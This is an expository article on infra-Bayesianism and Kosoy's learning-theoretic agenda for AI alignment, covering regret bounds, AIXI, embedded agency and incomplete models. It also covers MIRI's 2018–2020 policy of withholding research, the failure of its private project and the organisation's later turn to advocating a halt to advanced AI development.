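# Infra-Bayesianism and the learning-theoretic agenda: alignment theory developed in public

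## Agent foundations, learning theory and where the work was published

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and act when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, introduced it in 2020. It belongs to the learning-theoretic agenda (LTA), Kosoy's programme to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents from learning theory and use it for AI alignment. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including those that may become far more capable than their makers, pursue the goals people intend.

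The LTA belongs to agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how they should reason, with the aim of making alignment possible. Much other alignment research consists of experiments on existing AI models. An agent here is a system that builds a model of the world and uses it to choose actions that serve a goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did much to establish the field. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey written at MIRI, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) separate the engineering problem of building a learning agent from the problem of saying what such an agent is. Agent foundations deals with the second problem.

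Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, compares the hoped-for theory to cryptography. A proof that a cipher is secure reduces the question of security to assumptions that people can check, although it does not help a user whose password is a birthday. Kosoy wants a similar proof for the claim that an AI design is aligned. Kosoy argues that experiments alone cannot provide this, because without a theory nobody can be confident that results from today's systems carry over to larger or different ones.

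### Hypotheses, priors and regret

Learning theory is the part of computer science that studies how well an algorithm can learn and how much data it needs. The learner starts with a hypothesis class, which is a set of possible environments. A Bayesian learner also has a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before there are any data. After each observation, the learner raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the rest.

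A two-armed bandit is a gambling machine with two arms, each of which gives one point or nothing per pull. In this example, a learner considers two hypotheses, each with a prior probability of 0.5. Under hypothesis L, the left arm gives a point with probability 0.7 and the right arm with probability 0.4. Under hypothesis R, these probabilities are swapped. If the learner pulls the left arm and wins a point, its probability for L rises from 0.5 to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 0.64.

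Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with an agent that knew the right hypothesis from the start. Over T steps, with h as the true hypothesis and r₁, r₂ and so on as the rewards:

Regret(T, h) = (highest expected value of r₁ + … + r_T that any policy achieves in h) − (expected value of r₁ + … + r_T for the learner in h)

A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history. Suppose that L is true and the learner has 100 pulls. An agent that knew this would always pull the left arm and expect 70 points. Choosing by coin toss yields 55 on average, a regret of 15. A simple learner might try each arm ten times and then stay with the one that gave more points, settling ties by coin toss. Its ten trial pulls of the right arm lose 0.3 points each on average, a regret of 3. About 9% of the time, it then stays with the wrong arm and loses another 0.3 points on average on each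 of the remaining 80 pulls, for a total regret of 27. Its expected regret is therefore about 5.

Theorists look for a regret bound, a proven limit on regret that holds whichever hypothesis in the class is true. A useful bound grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The simple learner has no such bound because it sometimes settles permanently on the wrong arm, and its regret then keeps growing. Better algorithms occasionally retry the arm that looks worse.

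Some environments rule out a useful bound. Kosoy gives the example of traps, which are irreversible transitions. Under one hypothesis, action A leads permanently to a good state and action B to a bad one, while a second hypothesis reverses the two. The learner has to make this irreversible choice before it has learned anything, so no algorithm can do well under both hypotheses. Bandits have no traps, which makes them a convenient place to start but a poor model of a world where some mistakes can't be undone.

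The bandit calculation also assumed that L or R was true. Learning theorists call a setting realizable when the true environment is in the hypothesis class, and nonrealizable when it is not. If the machine's owner secretly swaps the two arms after 100 pulls, then after another 200, then another 400, and so on, neither L nor R describes the machine. A Bayesian learner with only those two hypotheses alternates forever between being almost certain of one and almost certain of the other.

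Bayesian learning does keep one guarantee here about its predictions. Demski and Garrabrant explain that its accumulated prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, exceeds that of any hypothesis in the class by at most log(1/p), where p is that hypothesis's prior probability. If p is one half, the excess is at most one bit. However, the known proofs that a Bayesian agent also chooses good actions assume realizability, and Kosoy notes that theorists understand nonrealizable settings much less well in reinforcement learning, where the learner acts and receives rewards, than in pure prediction.

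### AIXI and the learner inside its world

The LTA starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its hypothesis class contains every computable environment, meaning every environment a program could simulate. Its prior, the Solomonoff prior, favours simple environments: each extra bit in a program's length halves the program's weight. AIXI updates these weights after every observation, works out which plan has the highest expected total reward, and takes that plan's next action. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more on average across all computable environments, weighted by the Solomonoff prior, although another agent may earn more in a particular one. AIXI is not computable, so it serves as a theoretical limit rather than a design.

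AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. A robot, however, is a physical part of the world it has to model. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". An exact model of the world would have to include the robot and its memory, and therefore the model itself, and all of this would have to fit in that memory along with the rest of the universe.

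Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian learner needs more than a description of the world, even if the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe can be described briefly enough for a small robot to store. To update on an observation, the learner must know what probability each hypothesis gave to that observation, so it must be able to work out the hypothesis's consequences. Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, put the point in terms of computation in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). If the environment takes more computing than the learner can do, no hypothesis that the learner can run will describe it perfectly. This is always the case for a world that contains the learner, and possibly other agents more complex than the learner, so the realizable setting is a simplification for any real agent.

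Unlimited computing power does not fully solve the problem. AIXI's hypothesis class contains only computable environments, so it excludes any world with a second AIXI in it. In 2015 researchers at MIRI found a partial solution, the reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device. It answers at random wherever a definite answer would create a paradox. Agents with such an oracle can include one another among their hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach but concede that it still describes agents with unbounded computation. Kosoy also objects that many reflective oracles exist and that the method works only if all the agents use the same one, as if somebody had designed them together.

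Appel and Kosoy looked for guarantees that hold whenever the world has some simple property a learner can exploit, such as "every other bit is 0", however complicated the world is otherwise. They gave up trying to get the true world back into the hypothesis class.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent inside its world may also meet something that predicts it. The physicist William Newcomb devised a standard puzzle about this, which Nozick (1969) brought into philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) give the usual set-up in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Beforehand, a predictor with an excellent record put the million in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left the box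 empty otherwise.

One argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so whatever the opaque box contains, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The opposing argument compares expected payoffs, given what each choice indicates about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take only the opaque box average $990,000 and players who take both average $11,000. By this measure, taking only the opaque box is better whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

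Newcomb's problem matters to the LTA because it does not fit the usual mathematical model of an environment. In AIXI's hypotheses, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment responds to the actions the agent has taken so far. Newcomb's predictor responds to the agent's policy, including what the agent would do in situations that have not yet arisen. An agent whose hypotheses omit this dependence on policy has no correct description of the game, however long it plays. The problem is therefore also a simple case of nonrealizability, and a test for any theory meant to handle such cases.

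### The Alignment Forum

Kosoy and Appel published most of this work as posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the site launched in beta in July 2018 and officially that October, replacing an Agent Foundations Forum from about 2015. The team behind LessWrong, a larger discussion site, runs it. In a survey of 34 early users, theory-oriented alignment research of the kind typical of MIRI scored 4.4 out of 5, the highest rating of any type of content. This result fits the Forum's origins, though the sample is tiny.

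According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), some 50 to 100 members can post and comment without review, and can promote other people's posts from LessWrong to the Forum. Anyone else can submit a post and get a decision within three days. Both kinds of post also appear automatically on LessWrong, where everyone can discuss submissions while they await a decision. Readers comment and vote on posts, and the votes add to the author's "karma", a reputation score that the two sites count separately. The Forum presents this distributed rating as its form of peer review.

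In journal peer review, an editor asks a few specialists to examine a manuscript before publication, and they can ask for corrections or advise against publishing. For a mathematical paper, at least one qualified person has taken on the job of checking the proofs. Nobody has that job on the Alignment Forum. An expert may read a long post full of theorems carefully, or the post may only get votes from people who haven't checked the proofs.

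LessWrong also has a slower check, a yearly review of posts that are one to two years old. A post needs two preliminary votes to enter and at least one written review to reach the final ballot, where each further vote for the same post uses more of the voter's points than the last. The review can correct for early enthusiasm, but voters judge whether a post has turned out to be valuable, which they can do without having followed its proofs.

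Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, who are setting up a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, make a similar complaint about forums. In *An Alignment Journal* (2026) they grant that forums are fast but argue that they generally sacrifice certified quality and institutional standing for speed. A later post from the Alignment Journal describes forum feedback as extremely uneven, with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular work. The founders have a rival venue to promote, but Kosoy, who sits on its senior editorial board, evidently sees a use for one too. When the journal began inviting papers in September 2026, its scope included agent foundations and its conditions for acceptance included correct proofs. It also planned to pay reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 per paper, which suggests how much unpaid work the Forum's review had required of readers.

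### Insights with two uses

Anyone can read a forum post, including people who want to build more powerful AI and care little about alignment. This might matter for regret bounds, which Kosoy wants partly to find out whether an AI could learn human values from the information available in a practical amount of time. A bound that covers learning about values will usually cover learning about other things in the same class of environments, and the proof often comes with an algorithm that achieves the bound. A company could use that algorithm to make an agent more capable and ignore the part about values.

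Kosoy's case for the LTA suggests that alignment research can't easily avoid overlapping with capabilities research. An AI that lacks an aspect of intelligent agency that people do not understand is probably too weak to protect humanity from unaligned AI. If it has that aspect for reasons its designers cannot explain, it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target that they are likely to miss without that understanding. If this is right, alignment researchers need to know what makes agents capable, and that knowledge is useful to anyone who builds them.

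How worried one should be depends on whether this kind of theory ever reaches the people who build AI. So far it seems to have mattered little. Genewein and colleagues, Hutter among them, judge that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not directly yield a recipe for a combustion engine. They think it gives some support to the idea that current training methods could go a long way towards general intelligence, which is encouraging for builders but doesn't give them an algorithm. Kosoy uses the same comparison to argue for the value of theory, because an engineer who knows the concepts of heat and work reasons better about engines, even without calculating anything. The two remarks are compatible, but they make it awkward to claim both that agent foundations is too remote from practice to be dangerous and that it is close enough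 to make AI safe.

Alignment researchers disagree about whether to publish their work. Open work lets outsiders find mistakes and lets new people join, which matters a good deal in the learning-theoretic agenda, where, by Kosoy's account, most of the work lies ahead and many problems are ready for researchers to attack in parallel. But nobody can take back a published result, and the firms that train the largest models have far more people and computers to exploit it than a handful of alignment theorists do. In 2018 MIRI began to keep most new results internal, while Kosoy, then associated with the institute, went on posting in public.

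## MIRI withholds most of its research, 2018 to 2020

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would stop publishing most of its results. MIRI (2018) explained the decision in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a long post that several staff helped write and that appeared under the name of its executive director, Nate Soares. Under the new policy, which MIRI called nondisclosed-by-default, results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because MIRI expected a specific benefit to safety.

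The policy followed a change in MIRI's research. MIRI had worked mainly on agent foundations since 2014. In 2017 it added what it called new research directions, which grew out of ideas from Soares, Benya Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. These involved writing software to test ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell. The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks by adjusting their numerical settings in many small steps to reduce error. MIRI expected any very capable AI trained this way to be too opaque to align. It wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent and much easier to align, even if slower. MIRI disclosed a few general aims like this one but kept the technical content private.

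Soares described the purpose of both the old and the new research as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, a ten-year-old may be confused about how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. According to MIRI, the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Later mathematicians, including Georg Cantor, worked out coherent concepts that students can now learn. Soares thought that everyone, including MIRI, was still confused in this way about what it means to "aim" a powerful AI at a task.

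### Why MIRI preferred privacy

The speed of recent progress in machine learning alarmed many MIRI researchers, and explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders would have slowed their work. MIRI also doubted that outsiders would gain much from the explanations. Soares compared its results to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic effects but could convey his understanding only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and condensed it into a few equations, so most scientists could wait for those and not read the notebooks.

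MIRI's own example of a notebook was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Soares valued it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any such method. Machine-learning engineers had no use for it, and readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood why the institute had done the work. MIRI still "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction wasn't dangerous before publishing it, according to Anna Salamon, a member of its board.

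Privacy might also help people concentrate. Soares argued that early scientific work has often come from solitary or isolated people, perhaps because they don't have to keep translating a new idea into the language others already use. Start-up founders give similar reasons for working in secret. MIRI did not consider better concentration a major reason for privacy on its own.

MIRI worried more about how caution affected its researchers' thinking. They believed that an insight about alignment might help somebody build more powerful AI, and that it could take five or ten years to find out. Many of them, including Soares, reported flinching away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. MIRI therefore tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a long and irritating procedure. Researchers said they thought more freely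 and brainstormed more widely there. They no longer had to worry about an idea's dangers before mentioning it to colleagues, as they had before the policy, and could leave that question until somebody wanted to publish.

This is the most interesting of MIRI's reasons, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists of reports by a small group of colleagues, who knew which sessions were closed and why. Some support comes from biosecurity, where specialists avoid talking in public about how to prevent certain attacks because the discussion could give somebody the idea. A commenter called Davidmanheim drew this parallel on LessWrong, where Bensinger (2018) had opened a discussion of the policy in *On MIRI's new research directions*. Davidmanheim agreed that separating what you think about from what you discuss has a real drawback.

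### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

MIRI could not tell in advance whether a successful theory of alignment would be safe to publish. MIRI used two analogies to explain why.

Computers store many numbers only approximately, and the errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic shows how large the error could be by calculating with a lower and an upper limit for each number. If a number lies between 1.9 and 2.1, for instance, its square root lies between 1.37 and 1.45. This does not make the calculation faster, so whoever discovers interval arithmetic can publish it without any risk of speeding up matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in a neural network. If alignment theory is similar, it will make safe AI possible without making powerful AI any easier to build, and MIRI should spread it as widely as it can so that AI developers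 adopt it.

Probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand their algorithms. This is true even though nobody can sort photographs of cats with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it. If alignment theory turns out to be useful in the same way, publishing it could help people who want more powerful AI and don't care whether it is aligned. MIRI found it very hard to predict what a given insight would lead to, and concluded that it should delay publication, potentially for a very long time.

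The proofs of Kosoy's regret bounds often yield algorithms that anyone can use, so the bounds look more like probability theory than like interval arithmetic. MIRI's reasoning for withholding research therefore applies to the learning-theoretic agenda at least as much as to logical induction, but Kosoy still published.

Soares noted that if deep learning was already close to producing AI with general, human-like abilities, MIRI's ideas were unlikely to influence capabilities research before that happened. MIRI did not want to rely on this because its staff disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. AI companies have since made great progress with neural networks and gradient descent, so publication would probably have done less harm than MIRI feared, though nobody could be sure of that in 2018.

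MIRI's reasons are also in some tension. If its ideas were too unfinished to help other alignment researchers, they were probably too unfinished to help AI companies. MIRI could reply that the ideas would become dangerous only as they matured, but they might take just as long to become useful, and outside researchers can't start work on them until they have seen them. Soares accepted that the later MIRI released a finding, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it. But he also saw an advantage in waiting, because MIRI could decide later, with more knowledge, what to share and with whom. It might, for example, show a finding only to other closed research groups.

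### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI listed five costs of the policy:

- **Recruiting:** MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because sharing less meant fewer chances to try out a collaboration.
- **Help to others:** Researchers outside MIRI would progress more slowly without its latest insights.
- **Feedback:** MIRI would get fewer ideas and less criticism from visitors and from researchers elsewhere.
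- **Fundraising:** Donors would see less of the work and would find it harder to tell whether it deserved their support.
- **Secrecy itself:** Keeping research private would have social costs and take organisational effort.

MIRI expected these drawbacks to be substantial. It planned to work hard to offset some of the damage to recruiting, and Soares was not "very worried" about giving outside researchers less help. MIRI would probably feel the full effect of getting less feedback, having more trouble raising money and having to keep secrets. These drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier, but by 2018 money was less scarce and MIRI no longer thought outreach was its main strength.

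The comparison with Faraday's notebooks explains why Soares wasn't worried about outside researchers, since people who don't need the notebooks lose little by not seeing them. But a few researchers elsewhere were trying to resolve the same confusions. Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with them, which he called "a real cost", and invited them to get in touch or consider joining MIRI.

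Some readers who replied to Bensinger thought that outsiders had more to lose. TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited impact, and expected that duplicating MIRI's private findings would be frustrating. Donald Hobson pointed out that MIRI had left out future trainees. A bright young person who might join in five years would probably be reading its existing work to see whether the field suited them, and would then arrive with years of practice in the right kind of thinking. Hobson suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers could follow them without a formal paper. If Hobson is right, an organisation that stops helping outsiders also damages its own recruiting, and Soares should have been more worried than he was.

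In the same discussion, John_Maxwell raised a point in favour of some separation. He described a practice at NASA, where three teams independently write software to the same specification and the system follows the majority when their programs disagree. One team will make mistakes, but all three are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. Alignment researchers who work apart might likewise avoid sharing a fatal flaw, but they benefit only if somebody can compare their results. Ben Pace thought the policy was very bad for building up a field of alignment research but made sense for an organisation that had decided to concentrate wholly on research progress.

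MIRI's early figures give little indication of how much withholding research hurt its fundraising and hiring. In its review of 2018, MIRI reported raising just over $5.1 million, 12% less than in 2017, from 16% fewer donors. But 2017 had been an unusually good year because of high cryptocurrency prices, and the policy became public only towards the end of 2018. MIRI hired three researchers that year and aimed for ten by the end of 2019, but already thought it would probably miss that target. It was also spending heavily on recruitment, including eight workshops for computer scientists in 2018 that brought in one full-time employee and four interns.

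The same review showed another drawback, which was not on MIRI's list. Outsiders lost one of the few ways they had to check whether the research was going well. Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, had predicted how much progress MIRI would make in 2018 in each of five areas, with 1 meaning limited progress, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest. The published results fell short in three areas. Decision theory scored 2 instead of 3, robust delegation 1 instead of 2, and embedded world-models, which concern how an agent can represent a world that contains it, 1 instead of 3. More of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected, so MIRI warned readers not to treat the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not easily foresee what it would disclose.

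### The private project fails

MIRI (2020) reported in December 2020 that it would spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year. It had expected to spend about $6.8 million, and most of the difference came from moving staff out of Berkeley and taking other precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic. MIRI had spent about half as much in 2018. It had received $4.38 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. These totals don't show the expected difficulty with fundraising, but more than two thirds of the money came from a single source, and nobody knows how much MIRI would have raised if it had not withheld its research.

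In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on its new research directions steady and significant, though slower than it would have liked. A year later it again reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. Soares now wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI said that some of the project's staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue it and others were moving on to different experiments. MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about other groups' alignment proposals.

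Soares did not know which of three possible causes was to blame: MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the problem might be inherently difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. He still had some hope in the theory. MIRI gave up partly because the work was slow. It thought that the field had a deadline and that slow projects should make way for others with a real chance of meeting it.

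Secrecy could have contributed to two of the three causes. Outside critics might have noticed a flawed theory or a badly run project sooner, and MIRI had expected to lose this kind of feedback. We can't check, because the theory is still private. But a project to replace the central method of modern AI would probably have failed even if it had been public. The clearest argument against the policy, though progress may have been even slower without it, is that MIRI expected it in 2018 to speed up research significantly, and two years later its leaders gave up partly because progress was too slow.

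### The work that stayed public

MIRI kept publishing some research while the policy was in place. *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant's survey of agent foundations, came out in this period, and Kosoy's work was also part of MIRI's public research. In its review of 2018, MIRI listed Kosoy as a research associate and cited two of Kosoy's posts on quantilal policies, which limit how hard an agent pursues its goal. Kosoy also won first prize in one round of the AI Alignment Prize that year. Appel, a contractor and summer intern, published posts that included one on adapting reflective oracles to limited computing resources.

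By 2020 most of MIRI's other research was also nondisclosed-by-default, and MIRI cautioned that its published work was not representative of the whole. It named Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames as the most interesting public projects of the year. Cartesian frames are a way of modelling agency in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one chooses to divide a physical situation. Garrabrant intended them as a successor to the usual model, in which agent and environment persist through time and interact through a fixed channel of inputs and outputs.

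The update also mentioned that the *Journal of Applied Logics* had published a revised version of *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, an earlier paper by Kosoy and Appel. It is about finding good approximate answers to questions that are too hard to compute exactly. Kosoy and Appel could evidently publish in journals when they chose to, although they introduced infra-Bayesianism on a forum.

In a single update, MIRI's leaders gave up on the private research that had excited them most and praised public research by an associate and a former intern. Openness alone doesn't explain the difference. Soares and his colleagues wanted a practical new foundation for building AI, whereas Kosoy and Appel were trying to prove theorems, which is more likely to produce results within a year. MIRI also compared infra-Bayesianism only with its other public work, so outsiders can't tell how it ranked against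 the private research.

### From research to a campaign for a halt

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale. In 2023 it decided to put policy and communication ahead of research. Its leaders had come to believe that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Some of them found OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. Politicians and the public had also been more willing to listen to warnings about human extinction than MIRI had expected. In 2018 Soares had insisted that MIRI's work was not outreach, and that others concerned about AI were already doing plenty of it.

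By December 2025, MIRI's two teams worked on communication and governance, and it supported only a small amount of in-house technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). About seven people worked full-time on communication, including Soares and Yudkowsky, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had become a bestseller that autumn. The book argues that if anyone builds an AI far beyond human intelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The governance team was working out how governments could prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al.) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while leaving people free to use current, safe applications.

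MIRI now regards an urgent international pause in developing the most advanced AI as humanity's best chance of survival, and donors have supported its new course. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported $3.4 million from its first fundraiser in six years, followed by $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a daily service of AI news and commentary and described the institute's work since 2024 as telling policymakers and the public about the need for a global halt. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign on the risk of extinction. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) objected that the campaign's video gave no argument for why superintelligence would threaten anyone.

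There is no sign that MIRI has released the research it withheld. At the start of December 2026, the latest posts on its updates page were all about policy or public communication, and a long account of its activities from a year earlier did not mention a release. Parts of the research may have reached the public in another form, since in 2020 MIRI was considering whether to use some of its insights in later plans. At least one result had seemed close to publication. In 2018 Soares reported a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an agent can justify trusting a successor that reasons the same way it does. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and MIRI still described it as forthcoming in its review of that year.

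The policy makes a later release unlikely, because someone has to decide on it and would usually need to expect a specific safety benefit, which a failed project seldom seems to offer. Other researchers could still learn from the failure, however, and TurnTrout's worry about duplicated work applies to dead ends as much as to discoveries. Anyone now looking for an alignable alternative to gradient descent can read that MIRI tried to find one and largely failed, but can't find out which approaches it tried.

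## From the 2018 agenda to infra-Bayesianism in 2020

Kosoy set out the learning-theoretic agenda in a 2018 post. In the 2023 version, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy mostly kept the same philosophy but reported new results and changed the priorities slightly. It lists five problems that AIXI, the agenda's starting point, leaves unsolved.

### Five problems

AIXI needs unlimited computation, which no real agent has. Theorists know of some settings in which a learner can come close to the Bayesian optimum in reasonable time, such as environments with few states. But these results assume there are no traps, usually do not favour simple hypotheses, and cover environments much simpler than the real world. If there may be traps, even approximating the best Bayesian policy is NP-hard, which almost certainly means no fast algorithm can do it in general.

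The second problem is that AIXI does well only on average across a large collection of possible worlds. Kosoy wants a guarantee for each environment separately, such as a regret bound, because we live in only one world. Humans give some reason to think this is possible, since they evolved to gather berries and run away from lions but can also write code and design rockets.

Even without traps, such guarantees can be hard to obtain, because an agent may take a long time to learn a simple environment. Kosoy gives the example of a terminal that rewards the agent only after it enters the right password. This environment is very simple to describe, and the agent can always try again, but a password of 20 binary digits has about a million possibilities, so the agent needs about 500,000 attempts on average. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to overcome a further obstacle, nonrealizability.

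Third, AIXI's goal depends only on what it observes. People also care about things they never see, such as how many people suffer from malaria. An agent could estimate such things from its observations and maximise the estimate, but the estimate averages over many possible worlds, so a guarantee about it does not carry over to the world the agent is actually in.

AIXI also privileges its own viewpoint by favouring hypotheses that give a short description of its observations, whereas physicists look for short descriptions of particles and fields. Equations for the colours at each point on a person's retina would be very complicated, even if the underlying physics were simple. Kosoy returned to this problem in 2021 with infra-Bayesian physicalism.

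The last problem is how to recognise agents. AIXI models an ideal agent, but it does not help an observer work out which real systems are agents or what they want. Kosoy hopes to use a theory that does to learn values from human behaviour, and to study how evolution or machine learning can produce agents by accident. One difficulty is that any behaviour is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way.

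### Learning half of a sequence

Suppose that in a long sequence of bits, each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, as in 11 00 11 11 00. Even if a learner could find no rule for the odd-numbered bits, it could still predict half of the sequence perfectly once it noticed the repetition.

A Bayesian learner can fail to notice a pattern even when one of its hypotheses describes it correctly. Suppose the learner has two hypotheses with equal prior probabilities. Under hypothesis A, each odd bit is 0 with probability 0.9, and each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. Under hypothesis B, every bit is a fair coin toss. If every odd bit turns out to be 1 and every even bit repeats it, each pair has a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.25 under B, so each pair multiplies the odds in favour of B by 2.5. After ten pairs, the odds are more than 9,000 to 1. The learner has largely rejected A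 because it predicted the odd bits badly, so it now gives the next even bit about equal chances of being 0 or 1, although A was right about every even bit.

Adding hypothesis C, with random odd bits and repeated even bits, would solve this example. C gives each pair a probability of 0.5. But the learner would favor a hypothesis that gave the correct odd bit a probability of 0.9 and the correct even bit only 0.6, because 0.9 × 0.6 is 0.54. The learner has to find a good hypothesis about the whole sequence even if the goal is to predict only half of it.

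Solomonoff induction, which makes predictions with AIXI's prior, is a harder case because its hypothesis class combines the repetition with every computable guess about the odd bits. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter asked whether it would learn the even bits if the odd bits were incomputable, and remarked that every child would. Some programs stop before they print the next bit, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than one. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) showed that, with these probabilities, the predictor never becomes reliably confident about the even bits of certain sequences. The paper also showed that rescaling the probabilities to add up to one lets the predictor learn the repetition, along with any other computable pattern of this kind.

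*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that the rescaled version's squared errors on the bits fixed by a pattern have a finite sum, but the paper's bound on that sum grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies a predictor that can consult a reflective oracle. This predictor also learns patterns that only limit the probability of the next bit to a certain range, and the bound on its expected squared error grows only in proportion to the length of the pattern's description.

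Ideal Bayesian predictors can therefore learn partial patterns, which weakens the example as an argument against Bayesian learning in general. But neither predictor is computable or has to choose actions. A learner that can run on a computer has a limited set of hypotheses and can fail in the way described above.

### From incomplete models to a new theory

Kosoy had published a different solution before the 2018 agenda. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defined an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that the set contains every mixture of its members. The model for the repeated bits contains every distribution under which each even bit is certain to repeat the odd bit before it, with no restriction on the odd bits. Another incomplete model describes a noisy sensor with three possible readings, each of which always has a probability of at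 least 0.1.

Kosoy's forecaster treats its forecasts as prices in a betting market, an idea from logical induction. Each incomplete model has its own gamblers, whose bets make money if the model is true and the forecasts conflict with it. The forecaster sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group can't make a profit, which limits how much any one gambler can win. If the forecasts kept conflicting with a true model, its gamblers would win without limit, so the forecasts must converge to the model with probability one. This holds for every true model on an infinite list, even if an adversary who sees the forecasts chooses everything that the models leave open.

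According to Kusum, Kosoy's theorem covers a wider range of models but requires a specially constructed forecaster, whereas Kusum's applies to a form of Solomonoff induction itself and includes an error bound. Kosoy's forecaster makes predictions without acting on them, and Kosoy did not analyse how much computation it would need.

An agent that acts needs models of environments that respond to it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studied agents that cannot see their reward and have to estimate it through experiments, which may lower that reward. This was a step towards a theory of values about unobserved things. It also gave Kosoy and Appel a suitable space of environments for incomplete models. In this space, two environments are the same if no policy can tell them apart, and a mixture of environments is one of them picked at random at the start. But Kosoy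 and Appel could not find a good rule for updating a set of environments after an observation.

In 2020 Appel decided to combine Kosoy's scattered posts about incomplete models into one short post. Appel and Kosoy wrote that the approach "didn't really work" once they examined the mathematical details. Kosoy then found a more general mathematical object that included the earlier ideas as special cases, and the short post turned into five months of work. Kosoy came up with almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel filled in the proofs and wrote the text. They published the first posts in August 2020 under the title *Infra-Bayesianism*.

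### Credal sets and maximin

For a Bayesian, a hypothesis is a single probability distribution. The simplest kind of infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of distributions. For one toss of a coin, a credal set is an interval, such as all probabilities of heads from 0.3 to 0.45. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, here 0.3 and 0.45. The agent does not assign probabilities to the members of the set, so its uncertainty about them is Knightian.

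A Bayesian could instead assign probabilities to the members and take the average, an idea Kosoy discussed in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety. The average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits, and these can be wrong. Bayesian agents assume that the world is simple enough for them to compute, and Kosoy calls this a dogma because all of their hypotheses share it. A credal set can describe the even bits exactly and leave the odd bits open, even if nothing could compute the odd bits.

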